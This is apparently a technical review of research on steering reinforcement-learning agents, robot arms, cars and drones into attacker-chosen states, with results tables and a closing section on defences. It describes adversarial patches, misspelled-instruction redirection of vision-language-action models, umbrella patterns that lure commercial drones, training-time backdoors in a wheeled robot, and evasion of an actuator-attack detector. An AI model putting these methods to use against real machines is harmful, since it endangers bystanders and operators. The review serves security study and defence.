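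The comparison is fair when the two goals are the same. For example, an attacker who wants a Pong agent to lose can reverse the sign of its reward. Yamabe and colleagues note that this does not work for their task pairs, because the reward for opening a window is not the negative of the reward for closing it. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack meant to minimise the victim's total reward, so it is right to compare it with other reward-minimising attacks, but they would be the wrong baseline for a lure.

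An attack that isn't aimed at the target behaviour can still serve as a control. If random noise or a general drop in performance often produces that behaviour, as with closing the drawer, then disrupted agents tend to do it even without a targeted attack.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new attack on teams of agents that must respect safety limits. Its baselines include random noise, an attack that pushes the victim's action as far as possible from its normal one, and an attack that uses the victim's own estimates to maximise the predicted safety cost. According to the paper, the action-pushing attack does not explicitly aim for a higher safety cost. Beating noise shows that the violations are not accidental, and beating the cost-maximising attack shows that the new method is better at causing them.

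By this standard, the two robot arm studies chose their baselines well, since both gave SA-RL and PA-AD the attacker's goal. But the attacks still differed in their access to the victim. The preference-based attack used the victim's gradients and SA-RL did not, so its lead over SA-RL may come partly from the gradients as well as from the preferences. PA-AD also used gradients, but it performed poorly on many of these tasks even with the true reward.

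Tuning also affects the results. Given the true reward, SA-RL made the victim close the faucet 7 per cent of the time in *RAT* and 68 per cent of the time in Yamabe and colleagues' tests. For locking the door, the figures were 8 and 46 per cent. These comparisons assume that both papers name tasks after the attacker's goal. The victims were trained with different algorithms, which may explain the gap, but SA-RL is a weak baseline if it does poorly in one paper and is competitive in the other. Yamabe and colleagues warn that their own attack also depends heavily on tuning. They chose settings for SA-RL and PA-AD by the reward earned on the attacker's task, but it is unclear whether they did the same for the imitation attack. If they did, they tuned it with a reward function that the imitation attacker is not supposed to have.

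## Can an attacker steer an agent without touching its sensor feed?

An attacker who cannot tamper with a robot's sensor feed can still place an object in view of its camera, change how the physical world responds to its actions, or alter its commands on their way to the motors. Researchers have used all three methods to try to steer agents into chosen states.

### A patterned rectangle beside the track

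Buddareddygari and colleagues tried to steer a driving agent by fixing one patterned rectangle to the ground beside a simulated track. The actor-critic agent played CarRacing, a simple game that shows the track from above. It used the last four greyscale frames to set the steering, acceleration and braking.

The pattern never changes, but it appears at a different position and angle in each frame as the car moves. The attacker therefore has to work out how each spot of the pattern affects the car's actions over the whole window of 25 steps. Each step of the calculation runs as follows:

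1. Compute where the rectangle lies relative to the car.
2. Warp the pattern $P$ to that position and angle, and paste it into the frame: $\tilde{o}_t = o_t \odot (1-m_t) + m_t \odot w_t(P)$. The mask $m_t$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere, and $w_t$ is the warp.
3. Feed the altered frame to the victim's network, which outputs an action.
4. Predict the next frame from the unaltered frame and the action, using a learned world model.
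5. Measure the squared distance between the predicted frame and a picture of the target scene.

The attacker adds up the distances over the window and adjusts the pattern by gradient descent, which is possible because the warp, the victim's network and the world model are all differentiable. In the experiments, the attacker repeated this 1,000 times on the same stretch of track.

The world model is latent, meaning it predicts compressed frames instead of pixels. It was trained on runs in which the victim drove with random noise added to its actions, so the data also covered places the car normally avoids, such as the roadside.

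In the printed algorithm, the simulator supplies the true frame after every step, so prediction errors do not build up. However, gradients cannot pass through the simulator, so the attacker can trace the later effects of an early action mainly through a separate model of the car's motion, which determines where the pattern will appear.

### How well the rectangle worked

Buddareddygari and colleagues tested three situations, in which, without an attack, the car would go straight, turn left or turn right. In each situation, they compared the optimised pattern with ten random ones.

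| Normal route | Pattern | Mean squared change in actions | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Random | 0.064 | 0 |
| Straight | Optimised | 0.126 | −17.7% |
| Left turn | Random | 0.069 | 0 |
| Left turn | Optimised | 0.138 | −32.3% |
| Right turn | Random | 0.046 | −10.7% |
| Right turn | Optimised | 0.062 | −32.2% |

The random patterns on the left turn changed the car's actions more than the optimised pattern did on the right turn, but they didn't reduce its reward. Changes in the car's actions only take it somewhere else if they push it in the same direction.

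Neither measure shows whether the car reached the target. The evidence for that is plotted paths and final frames. In all three situations the car reached the target location, but its orientation did not quite match. On the straight road, for example, the target picture showed the car completely off the road to the right, but the attacked car ended up only partly off it. The evidence includes no success rate over many trials and no test with a car that arrives at a different speed.

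On the straight road, the attack worked as well or better when the rectangle was moved closer to the track without changing its pattern. It became weaker when the rectangle was further away and partly out of view.

They also varied the window and the pattern's strength on the straight road. The table shows the remaining distance to the target picture, so lower is better.

| Strength (ε) | 15 steps | 25 steps | 30 steps |
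|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.078 |

The two stronger patterns did best with 25 steps. The rectangle left the car's view between steps 25 and 30, and the attacker had no influence after that. An attacker using a fixed object can therefore lure the victim only while the object is in view.

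The three main tests used a strength (ε) of 0.9. At 0.1, the optimised pattern changed the car's actions no more than a random pattern did. These values are not comparable to the budgets of sensor attacks, because the pattern replaces the pixels behind it and ε limits how bright it can be. A strength of 0.1 gives an almost black rectangle, while 0.9 allows nearly every shade of grey. The table has no value for an unattacked car, so it is unclear how much the attack reduced the distance to the target.

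The attacker needs the victim's full network, and all the tests took place in simulation. The view from above made the task easier, since the attacker mostly had to shift and rotate the pattern. With a camera behind a windscreen, the attacker would also have to account for a roadside sign that starts out tiny and grows as the car approaches.

### Specifying the route instead of the destination

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on the road in the driving simulator CARLA. One of their attacks, which they called hijacking, makes a car take the turn the attacker chose at a junction.

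The victim car follows navigation commands such as "turn left". To prepare the attack, the researchers changed the command to the attacker's direction, let the car drive through the junction, and recorded its steering angles. They then restored the original command and searched for lines that made the car's steering match the recording. An attack succeeded only if the car took the attacker's turn without leaving its lane or hitting anything.

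They searched for effective lines using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries the lines with the highest expected improvement. They could not use gradients, because each candidate required a simulated drive of 20 to 40 seconds.

| Route without attack | Attacker's route | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight | 23.7% |
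| Straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight | Left | 0% |

These percentages are apparently shares of the patterns tried during the search. An attacker needs only one pattern that works, so even 1.4 per cent may be enough. The figures do not measure how reliably the best pattern would work on a second car. Boloor and colleagues caused traffic violations in all six cases, including the one in which no hijack succeeded, so here too disrupting the victim was easier than steering it.

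The hijacked agent had learned to drive by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning. CARLA also comes with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which was easier to disrupt than the imitation-trained agent in the crash experiments, but the hijacking experiments did not include it.

Unlike the patterned rectangle, this attack needs neither the victim's gradients nor a world model. However, the attacker has to supply the whole route as a sequence of steering angles, whereas with the rectangle the attacker specifies only the final scene and the optimiser finds the route. The timing of the sequence is fixed, so if the lines also make the car speed up, as they did in one of the crash experiments, the car turns in the wrong places.

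### A display that moves with the victim

An attacker cannot adjust painted lines or roadside signs when the victim responds unexpectedly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put the pattern on a screen at the back of a car that drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. The attacker can change the picture at any time, and the screen stays in view from one junction to the next.

The attacker prepares five pictures, each meant to make the victim steer at a different angle: 18 degrees left, 6 degrees left, straight ahead, 6 degrees right or 18 degrees right. One optimisation adjusts each picture to produce the wanted steering, while another adjusts the background and navigation signals, within limits, to make the picture fail. This should produce pictures that still work when the scene changes.

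During the attack, a camera on the lead car tracks the victim. From its sideways distance $l$ to the attacker's route and its heading error $\Delta\theta$, the attacker computes a steering correction

$$\Delta\phi = -k_l\, l - k_\theta\, \Delta\theta$$

where $k_l$ and $k_\theta$ are fixed weights, and shows the picture that comes closest to it. If the victim has drifted to the left of the route, for example, the screen shows a picture for steering right. The attacker therefore needs no prediction of where the victim will go, because each new picture corrects the errors that have already occurred.

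Sun and colleagues tested two driving networks in CARLA, each trained on recorded driving. Each network came within a few metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Across both networks, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction, 23 of 26 with two, and 20 of 26 with three. The steering moved in the intended direction only about three out of four times when the picture changed, so constant corrections made up for many failures.

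The attacker's routes differed from the victims' at every junction, so the victims were unlikely to arrive by chance. Still, a driving network may tend to follow the car in front whatever that car's screen shows. Runs with a blank screen would show how much of the success came from the pictures, but the paper reports none.

The same approach works on other machines. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a drone carries patterns that make another drone follow a chosen path. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) tests objects that draw a robot's gripper towards themselves.

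### Changing how the world responds

A dynamics attack changes what the agent's commands do, for example by altering a road's surface or shifting the weight in a robot's body. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker looks for dynamics $\mathcal{M}'$ under which the victim is in a target state $s_g$ at step $t$:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \arg\min_{\mathcal{M}} \big\|s_g - \mathbb{E}[s_t \mid \pi, \mathcal{M}, s_0]\big\|$$

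The attacker must be able to run the victim under different dynamics and see where it ends up, but does not need to know the victim's network. The experiments compared random search with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, whose reward was 1 divided by the distance to the target. The attacker could change the mass and inertia of two simulated robots' body parts, and the road's friction and the size of its bumps in the driving simulator TORCS. No value could change by more than 10 per cent.

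| Victim | Values the attacker could change | Distance to target, random search | Distance to target, learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (runs on two legs) | 32 | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper (hops on one leg) | 20 | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| Car | 10 | 25.02 | 22.75 |

Only the Hopper clearly reached its target, which was to turn over. The car's distance fell by just 9 per cent. The table does not include the distance without an attack or the variation between runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

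The reward may explain part of the contrast. It rises only from 0.040 to 0.044 as the distance falls from 25.02 to 22.75, so a distant attacker learns little from getting closer. At the Hopper's final distance, the reward is 588. A reward for each reduction in distance would have guided the car's attacker better.

The Hopper is also easier to destabilise than a driving agent, because a small disturbance can grow in a robot balancing on one leg, whereas a driving agent corrects it. In the lane example, the car halves its distance from the centre at each step. If a slippery road made its steering 10 per cent weaker, the car would keep 55 per cent of that distance at each step instead of 50, and would still return to the centre.

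The choice of targets may also have helped. Each target came from a run under abnormal dynamics, so some change to the dynamics was known to produce it, though perhaps one larger than 10 per cent. An attacker who wants the agent in a specific state, such as in a particular ditch, can't be sure that any change to the dynamics would put it there.

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that dynamics attacks are a more realistic risk than attacks on observations or actions, because the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's software. But the attacker in its simulator could adjust 32 values independently, whereas strapping a weight to a real robot changes several of them together. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) criticises earlier work on altered environments for not aiming at feasible attacks. Its own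 attacker is limited to static changes that could also arise in the original environment.

### Altering the agent's commands

The third option is to change the agent's commands after it issues them. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this to two simulated robots trained to drive to a goal. The "Point" robot can turn and move forwards or backwards, and the "Car" robot has two independently driven wheels.

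The attacker is a second policy that adds a perturbation to every command. Its reward at each step is the reduction in the robot's distance to the attacker's goal, minus 1 if the robot is at its own goal. Whenever the robot reaches either goal, the simulator generates a new pair of goals, so a 1,000-step episode can include many successes.

One version of the attacker saw the robot's observations and commands, and the other saw only the commands. The table shows the average number of goals reached per episode when the two goals were at least 1.5 units apart.

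| Robot | What the attacker saw | Attacker's goals reached | Robot's own goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Observations and commands | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Point | Commands only | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Car | Observations and commands | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Car | Commands only | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The attacker that did not see the observations did better on both robots. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain what the attacker needs, so the observations only add noise to its training. This makes an attack easier, because the attacker has to tap only one channel. However, both attackers also received the distance to the attacker's goal, so even the one without observations needs some way to locate the robot.

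An attacker that sees everything can ignore the extra information, so the result reflects how easily the attackers trained, not how strong an attack can be. On the Point robot, two of the five attackers that saw everything learned to earn high rewards, as did four of the five that saw only commands. If the failed attackers had never reached a goal, the successful ones in the two groups would have had similar averages, about 13 and 14 goals per episode. The failed attackers probably reached a few goals by luck, so these averages are rough estimates.

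A successful attacker had nearly complete control. In a later test on robots selected for being vulnerable, the attacked robots reached 10.1 of the attacker's goals per episode, while the same robots reached 10.9 of their own goals without interference. There was no test with random perturbations of the commands, so the results don't show how often a disturbed robot reaches the attacker's goal by accident.

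Some victims were much harder to steer than others. Lee and colleagues trained 20 versions of the Car robot and found that those that often commanded full power in one direction or the other resisted better. The likely reason is that extreme commands leave the attacker with a smaller forceable action set. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1 and the attacker can add or subtract up to 1. If the robot's command is 0, the attacker can turn it into any command. If it is 1, the attacker can lower it only as far as 0, which stops the motor but doesn't reverse it.

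### Does the victim fight back?

Lee and colleagues expected attacks on commands to be harder than attacks on observations. The victim still receives the true state, so if it goes off course, it corrects the error at the next step. An attacker who controls the observations can hide the error.

Tampering with an agent's observations differs from tampering with its actions if the attacker can replace the observations entirely, but the difference can disappear when the attacker's budget is small. In the lane example, shifting the car's measured position by −0.2 metres has the same effect as adding 0.1 metres directly to the steering command. Both make the car settle 0.2 metres from the centre.

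With no limit on the perturbation, attacks on commands can be the stronger kind, as they were in McMahan and colleagues' grid experiment.

An attacker who alters the road can achieve the same displacement with less effort. If the road slopes enough to push the car 0.1 metres sideways at every step, the car again settles 0.2 metres from the centre and stays there as long as the slope continues. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes this persistence as a basic difference between altering the environment and altering observations, since a perturbed observation directly affects only one decision. But the attacker can't easily change the slope once the car is on it, so a push that turns out too strong is hard to correct.

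A roadside object, by contrast, can mislead the car only while it is in view. Suppose a sign makes the car misjudge its position by the same 0.2 metres, but only for three steps. The car moves 0.175 metres off centre, but five steps after the sign has gone out of view, it is less than a centimetre off. The object therefore has to lure the car into the chosen state while still visible, or put it somewhere it cannot easily leave, such as the wrong street.

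Attacks on commands may also be harder to detect, because they do not directly affect the observations. Wang, Li and Shi (2025), in *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker to push a simulated vehicle off its planned path while avoiding a detector that compares the vehicle's predicted and estimated positions. The detector flagged only 7 to 15 per cent of the attacked steps. However, the vehicle used a conventional controller, and the attack had no target destination. An attacker with a particular destination would have less freedom to choose perturbations that the detector misses.

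## How far do these results carry over to real robots, drones and vehicles?

Researchers have pulled real drones towards an attacker, frozen a robot arm with a printed picture, and sent another arm to the wrong task by misspelling its instruction. Few of these machines were trained by reinforcement learning. The results on steering cars with painted lines or a display on the car in front come from simulators. Researchers staged all the hardware attacks described below on their own equipment, so the results show that such attacks are possible, not that criminals have carried them out.

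### Patterns that mislead robot arms

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a robot's next movement. Developers train these models mainly by imitation, on recordings of robots doing tasks. OpenVLA, an open-source model that researchers often attack, represents each movement as seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. It picks each position and rotation value from 256 options, much as an image classifier picks a label, so attacks developed for classifiers can also force a robot's movements.

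Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked models that control robot arms by placing a small colourful patch in the camera's view. The targeted patch pushes one or more of the seven numbers that control the arm towards zero in every frame, which should stop the arm from moving in the corresponding directions. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of its tasks without a patch, 28.3 per cent with a patch of random noise, and 100 per cent with a patch aimed at all three position numbers.

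These rates measure how often tasks failed, not how often the patch forced the targeted value to zero. A patch aimed at one of the rotations caused only 67.6 per cent of tasks to fail because, according to Wang and colleagues, many tasks don't need that rotation. A patch that forced that rotation to zero every time would therefore have scored poorly, while one that just made the arm flail would have scored well. The model's outputs moved closer to the target values as the patch grew from 3 to 10 per cent of the image, which is better evidence of control.

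Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures and drive the robot towards one chosen action, such as freezing or moving forward. With access to OpenVLA's gradients, they made every simulated task fail. When they could see only the model's output actions, 86 per cent of tasks failed, compared with 39.5 per cent with an ordinary picture in the scene. These figures also count task failures, which can happen without the robot taking the chosen action. Han and colleagues define a better measure of targeting, the share of time steps at which the robot takes that action, and describe the result as high.

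Their test on a real Franka arm is more convincing. The arm had to put a slice of bread into a basket. It froze when the experimenters put the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. However, they did not report a success rate.

Other attacks tested on real robot arms were designed only to make the robot fail its task. Wang and colleagues' untargeted patch succeeded in just over 43 per cent of 100 trials on a UR10e arm. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a patch from only the first frames of a task, and the patch had to keep working for the rest of the task. When the attacker saw the first 40 frames, 72 to 90 per cent of simulated tasks failed, depending on the task type. The patch also significantly reduced task success on real robots.

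### Choosing the final state with a misspelled instruction

The closest counterpart to the enchanting attack changes the robot's instruction instead of its camera image. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, choose a final state and then alter a few characters of the instruction before the robot starts. In one example, the robot receives "put the bowl on the staove" and puts the bowl on the plate. The altered instruction must still read like the original and must not mention the plate.

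The attacker finds such a misspelling as follows:

1. Give the victim the attacker's real instruction, "put the bowl on the plate", to check that it can do the task.
2. Record what the victim sees while it follows the original instruction and while it follows the attacker's.
3. Try many small misspellings on these recordings, and keep those that produce actions most like the ones for the plate.
4. Run the best misspellings through the whole task, add what the victim saw to the recordings, and repeat.

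The last step is necessary because a misspelling that shifts the arm's first reach also changes every later image, so it may fail on the new images even if it works on old recordings.

Hussenot and colleagues needed a second trained agent to provide the target policy for their victims. Here the victim's own policy serves as the target, because it can already put a bowl on a plate.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested nine models in simulation and counted an attack as successful only if the robot ended in the attacker's chosen state and failed its original task. Success rates ranged from 82.8 to 97.5 per cent, and the attacks typically changed two to five characters. These are the best figures for any lure on this kind of robot, but they cover only episodes in which the model could do both tasks when asked directly. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task in 69.4 per cent of episodes, so the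 attack's 91.8 per cent success rate against it amounts to at most 64 per cent of all episodes.

The rates also measure how often the search found a misspelling that worked from one fixed starting position, not how often the same misspelling would work if the bowl were ten centimetres further left. An attacker would have to test misspellings beforehand in a close copy of the scene.

The attack also worked on a real SO-100 arm, with models fine-tuned for that arm. The arm succeeded far less often at its original task when given the altered instructions.

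Puthumanaillam and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the victim can stray from the attacker's route. Let $e_k$ be the difference between the victim's action at step $k$ and the action that a policy leading to the target would take in the same state. Let $D_k$ be the distance between the attacked run and a run of that policy. Both runs start in the same state, so $D_0 = 0$, and each later distance is limited by the one before it:

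$$D_{k+1} \le \alpha D_k + L_u e_k, \qquad \alpha = L_s + L_u L_*$$

Here $L_s$ and $L_u$ limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and the action, and $L_*$ limits how strongly the policy's action depends on the state. If the differences are small enough, the victim must end near the target.

However, the formula counts every influence as increasing the error, even those that correct it. For the lane-keeping car that halves its distance from the centre at each step, $\alpha$ is $1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. If the first of 40 actions is wrong by a millimetre, the formula allows a final error of up to about 7.4 kilometres, although the car would correct almost all of the error within a few steps. The evidence that the attack works therefore has to come from the experiments.

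### Policies that imitate demonstrations

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* tested robot policies that learn from demonstrations without written instructions. The attacker adds the same perturbation to every camera image, chosen to maximize the policy's training loss over a set of recordings. For the simplest of the five algorithms, this loss is the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.

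When the attacker had access to the victim's network, the attack reduced average task success by at least 65 per cent. In the attacker's best cases, perturbations computed on one algorithm's policy and applied to another's reduced success by 88 per cent at lifting a cube, and by 99 and 100 per cent on two harder tasks.

The attacker aimed only to make the agent fail, and all the tests took place in simulation. The perturbation also covers the entire image, so an attacker could not reproduce it by putting a sticker in the scene.

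### Drones that follow the wrong thing

In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, the victim is a tiny drone that follows a person. A neural network estimates the person's position from the camera image, and a conventional controller flies the drone to keep the person in the centre of the view. A second drone carries two printed patterns. The network's estimate shifts to one of five false positions, depending on which pattern is shown and where it appears in the image. At each moment, the attacker chooses the pattern and placement that should bring the victim closest to the path the attacker has planned for it.

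In real flights, the attacker tried to make the victim follow a smooth curve that swung half a metre to each side. The table shows the victim's average distance from the attacker's planned path.

| Who was in the room with the victim | Average distance from the path |
|---|---|
| A person only | 0.57 m |
| The attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Both | 0.34 m |

The attack worked best with a person present, which is odd because the person should have competed for the victim's attention. According to the paper, the victim did follow the person for part of the flight, but the person happened to walk in a way that reduced the error.

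The distances are also large for such a small curve. If the curve was a sine wave, a drone that hovered at its midpoint would have been 0.32 metres away on average. The flights show that a pattern can draw the victim away from a person, but they are weak evidence that it can keep the victim on a path. The experimenters blame the large errors on drag from the printed patterns, which forced the attacking drone to fly slowly.

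In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) pursued the simpler goal of luring a camera drone closer. Many camera drones can follow a person at a fixed distance. A tracking network draws a box around the person, and the drone flies forward when the box shrinks and backward when it grows. The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies closer until the box regains its original size.

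An object's width in an image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the false box covers an area $r$ times as wide as the person, a drone that started at distance $d_0$ stops at $r\,d_0$. With $r = 1/2$, a drone that started at 12 metres stops at 6. To bring the drone even closer, Xie and colleagues designed patterns with smaller and smaller details, so that the box keeps shrinking relative to the umbrella as the drone approaches.

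They first tested the umbrellas on tracking networks they had full access to. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box reached its original size. Both patterns with progressively smaller details brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, while the others never did. All the patterns brought it within 9 metres every time, but the drone started 6 to 12 metres away, so in some trials it was already that close. Each rate comes from seven trials, so even 100 per cent is compatible with a true rate as low as 59 per cent.

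The tests on three commercial drones used real flights, ten per drone, and no knowledge of their software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

These are the strongest results on products that people can buy. A recording of the DJI Mini 4 Pro's control screen shows the tracking box locked onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone descends towards the attacker. In separate demonstrations, Xie and colleagues caught this drone with a net gun and knocked down the HoverAir with the umbrella. But the attacker controls only the distance, and the drone always ends up near the umbrella, so an attacker could not use this to send it to a chosen rooftop.

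### A wheeled robot trained by reinforcement learning

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, attacked a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot trained by reinforcement learning to drive to a goal and avoid obstacles. A printed patch on the floor made the real robot turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle. The patch worked in 83.5 per cent of trials on a policy trained with one algorithm and 76.3 per cent on a policy trained with another. Without the patch, the robot still reached its goal about 90 per cent of the time.

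Huang and colleagues' attack changes the victim during training. They altered 5 per cent of the training steps so that the policy would learn to respond to a small printed patch. An attacker targeting a robot that has already been trained has to find a pattern it already responds to, which is harder. The result shows that a policy trained this way can respond to the patch as a command on a real robot, but not that an untampered policy would.

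### Does it matter how the victim learned?

| Victim | How it learned | What the attacker chose | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models, patches | Imitation | One repeated action, or just failure | Simulation and real arms |
| Vision-language-action models, altered text | Imitation | Final state | Simulation and a real arm |
| Other imitation policies | Imitation | Just failure | Simulation |
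| Person-following drone | Labelled images | Flight path | Real flights |
| Tracking drones | Labelled video (research models) | Shorter distance | Hand-carried drone and real flights |
| TurtleBot3 | Reinforcement learning, with tampering | One action | Real robot |

An attacker needs only the trained network to force an action. The attacker can calculate how the image pixels affect the network's output regardless of how the network was trained, so this part of the attack carries over from reinforcement learning to imitation learning and vice versa.

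Some attacks on reinforcement learning agents use the victim's estimates of future reward, which an imitation policy doesn't have. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* argues more broadly that methods that rely on rewards and repeated trials in the environment don't apply to imitation learning. This is true of attacks that use the victim's reward, but an attacker who can run the victim many times could still train a perturbation generator on a reward the attacker defines.

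The victim's range of skills probably matters more than its training algorithm, because a more versatile robot gives the attacker more behaviours to choose from. Yamabe and colleagues could not make a robot open a drawer when it had only learned to close one. A vision-language-action model may have learned to do both, so the attacker only has to make it confuse one task with the other.

The drone results carry over less well to reinforcement learning agents. In these drones, the network only outputs the person's location, and a simple, known rule converts that location into movement. The attacker can therefore work out in advance that making the box around the person smaller brings the drone closer. A policy that turns images directly into motor commands has no such rule, so the attacker has to learn how it will respond.

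### What stands between an Atari result and a working machine

An Atari agent's only input is the screen, which the attacker can rewrite, but many robots combine several sensors. The TurtleBot3 used a camera and a laser scanner, and the attacker could influence only the camera. Three earlier backdoor methods that had done well in simulation succeeded only 12 to 57 per cent of the time on this robot. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the readings the attacker can't control, but they report no run without the scanner, so printing and lighting may also have contributed.

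Extra sensors also help only if the network uses them. The imitation policies received accurate measurements of the robot's own position along with the perturbed images and still failed. None of the hardware tests involved a road vehicle, let alone one that checks its cameras against radar.

A robot that keeps observing its surroundings can correct its mistakes. The Franka arm went back to its task as soon as the patch was gone, so the attacker had to keep the patch in view. But the same feedback can help an attacker. The tracking drone flies closer to correct what looks like a growing distance, and it sees the pattern more clearly as it approaches.

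Atari experiments usually assume that the attacker has the victim's network, but the makers of commercial robots rarely publish theirs. Only one of the umbrellas that Xie and colleagues printed fooled the commercial drones. They also tested its pattern on video, measuring the share of frames in which the tracker locked onto a small part of the umbrella, averaged over several thresholds. The pattern scored 42 per cent on the network they designed it for and an average of 18.2 per cent on other networks. Patterns with progressively smaller details had worked best on known networks but transferred less well than this one.

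Even a small change to a known network can weaken an attack. The person-following drone runs a version of its network with rounded weights. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, patterns computed on the original network had up to four times as much error on the rounded network as patterns computed on the rounded network itself. With another optimisation method, the error was only 13 per cent larger.

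An attacker who doesn't know the network can compensate by querying it many times. Han and colleagues' black-box attack uses 204,800 queries to make one patch, which would take more than 11 hours at five queries a second. Someone who owns the same model could feasibly do this, but a stranger in a warehouse could not. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* needs no queries, but the attacker has to alter the sensor readings directly.

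Light, distance and viewing angle also change. Researchers prepare for this by randomly varying the pattern's brightness, colour and angle while they compute it. Xie and colleagues varied the viewing angle by only 5 degrees either way, because they assumed the attacker would point the umbrella at the drone. Their best patterns scored 53.6 per cent on average for people and places used in training, and 34 per cent when both were new. A new place alone did not lower the score. For the robot arms, the failure rate dropped from 100 per cent in simulation to about 43 per cent on the UR10e, which gives a rough idea of how much the attack weakens outside the simulator, although the tasks differed too.

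There is little evidence on whether independent safety systems would stop a lure. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never came within half a metre of the attacker, while the two lighter drones often did. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks its tracking results more carefully, but the starting distances could also explain the difference. The umbrella that worked had no progressively smaller details, so it should bring a drone to a roughly fixed fraction of its starting distance. If that fraction were a quarter, a drone starting 2 metres away would stop at 0.5 metres, and one starting 12 metres away would stop at 3 metres. Testing all three drones from the same distance would have distinguished between the two explanations.

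## What protects an agent from being steered?

Developers can make a policy react less to small changes in its input, train it against a simulated attacker, or check each observation before the agent acts on it. Most tests of these defences use attacks designed only to lower the agent's return, so a defence that passes can still leave the agent easy to steer.

### Why protecting the return is not enough

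In the earlier driving example, an attacker stops a car at a junction for five steps, and the car loses 5 of its 300 points. A certified defence that guarantees at least 290 points under attack would permit this. Regret-based training would also permit it, because it minimises the difference between the agent's return with and without an attack, and 5 points is a tiny difference. In adversarial training, the agent practises against a simulated attacker that tries to minimise the agent's return. That attacker would learn to crash the car, so the agent would get little practice at resisting an attacker who wants it to stop.

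Yamabe and colleagues make this objection to all three kinds of defence and propose to limit the attacker's gain instead:

$$\min_\pi \; -J(\pi) + \lambda\Big(\max_\nu J_{tgt}(\pi\circ\nu) - J_{tgt}(\pi)\Big)$$

Here $J$ is the victim's return, $J_{tgt}$ is the return under the attacker's reward, $\pi\circ\nu$ is the victim's behaviour under the attack $\nu$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on robustness. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, the objective becomes ordinary robust training. Otherwise the defender can't compute it, because only the attacker knows the attacker's reward, so the defender needs a bound that holds for every possible attacker goal.

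### A bound on the attacker's gain

Yamabe and colleagues derived such a limit from the policy's sensitivity, meaning how much its action probabilities change when the attacker alters the input. Let $K_t$ be the average KL divergence at step $t$ between the victim's action probabilities with and without the attack, taken over the states the victim visits when nobody interferes. Let $\bar{R}$ be the largest reward the attacker can earn in one step, and $\Delta$ the attacker's gain in average reward per step, with later steps discounted. Then

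$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\bar{R}}\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t K_t$$

(The theorem states this for discounted returns, which are $1/(1-\gamma)$ times larger than the average. The proof uses the average, and the inequality can fail for the returns themselves.)

The attacker can gain only by changing how often the victim visits each state and takes each action there. Pinsker's inequality limits this change by a KL divergence, which is at most the sum of the changes in the victim's actions so far. Early changes matter most because a changed action at step $t$ affects every later state, and $\gamma^t$ is the share of the total discounted reward still to come at that point.

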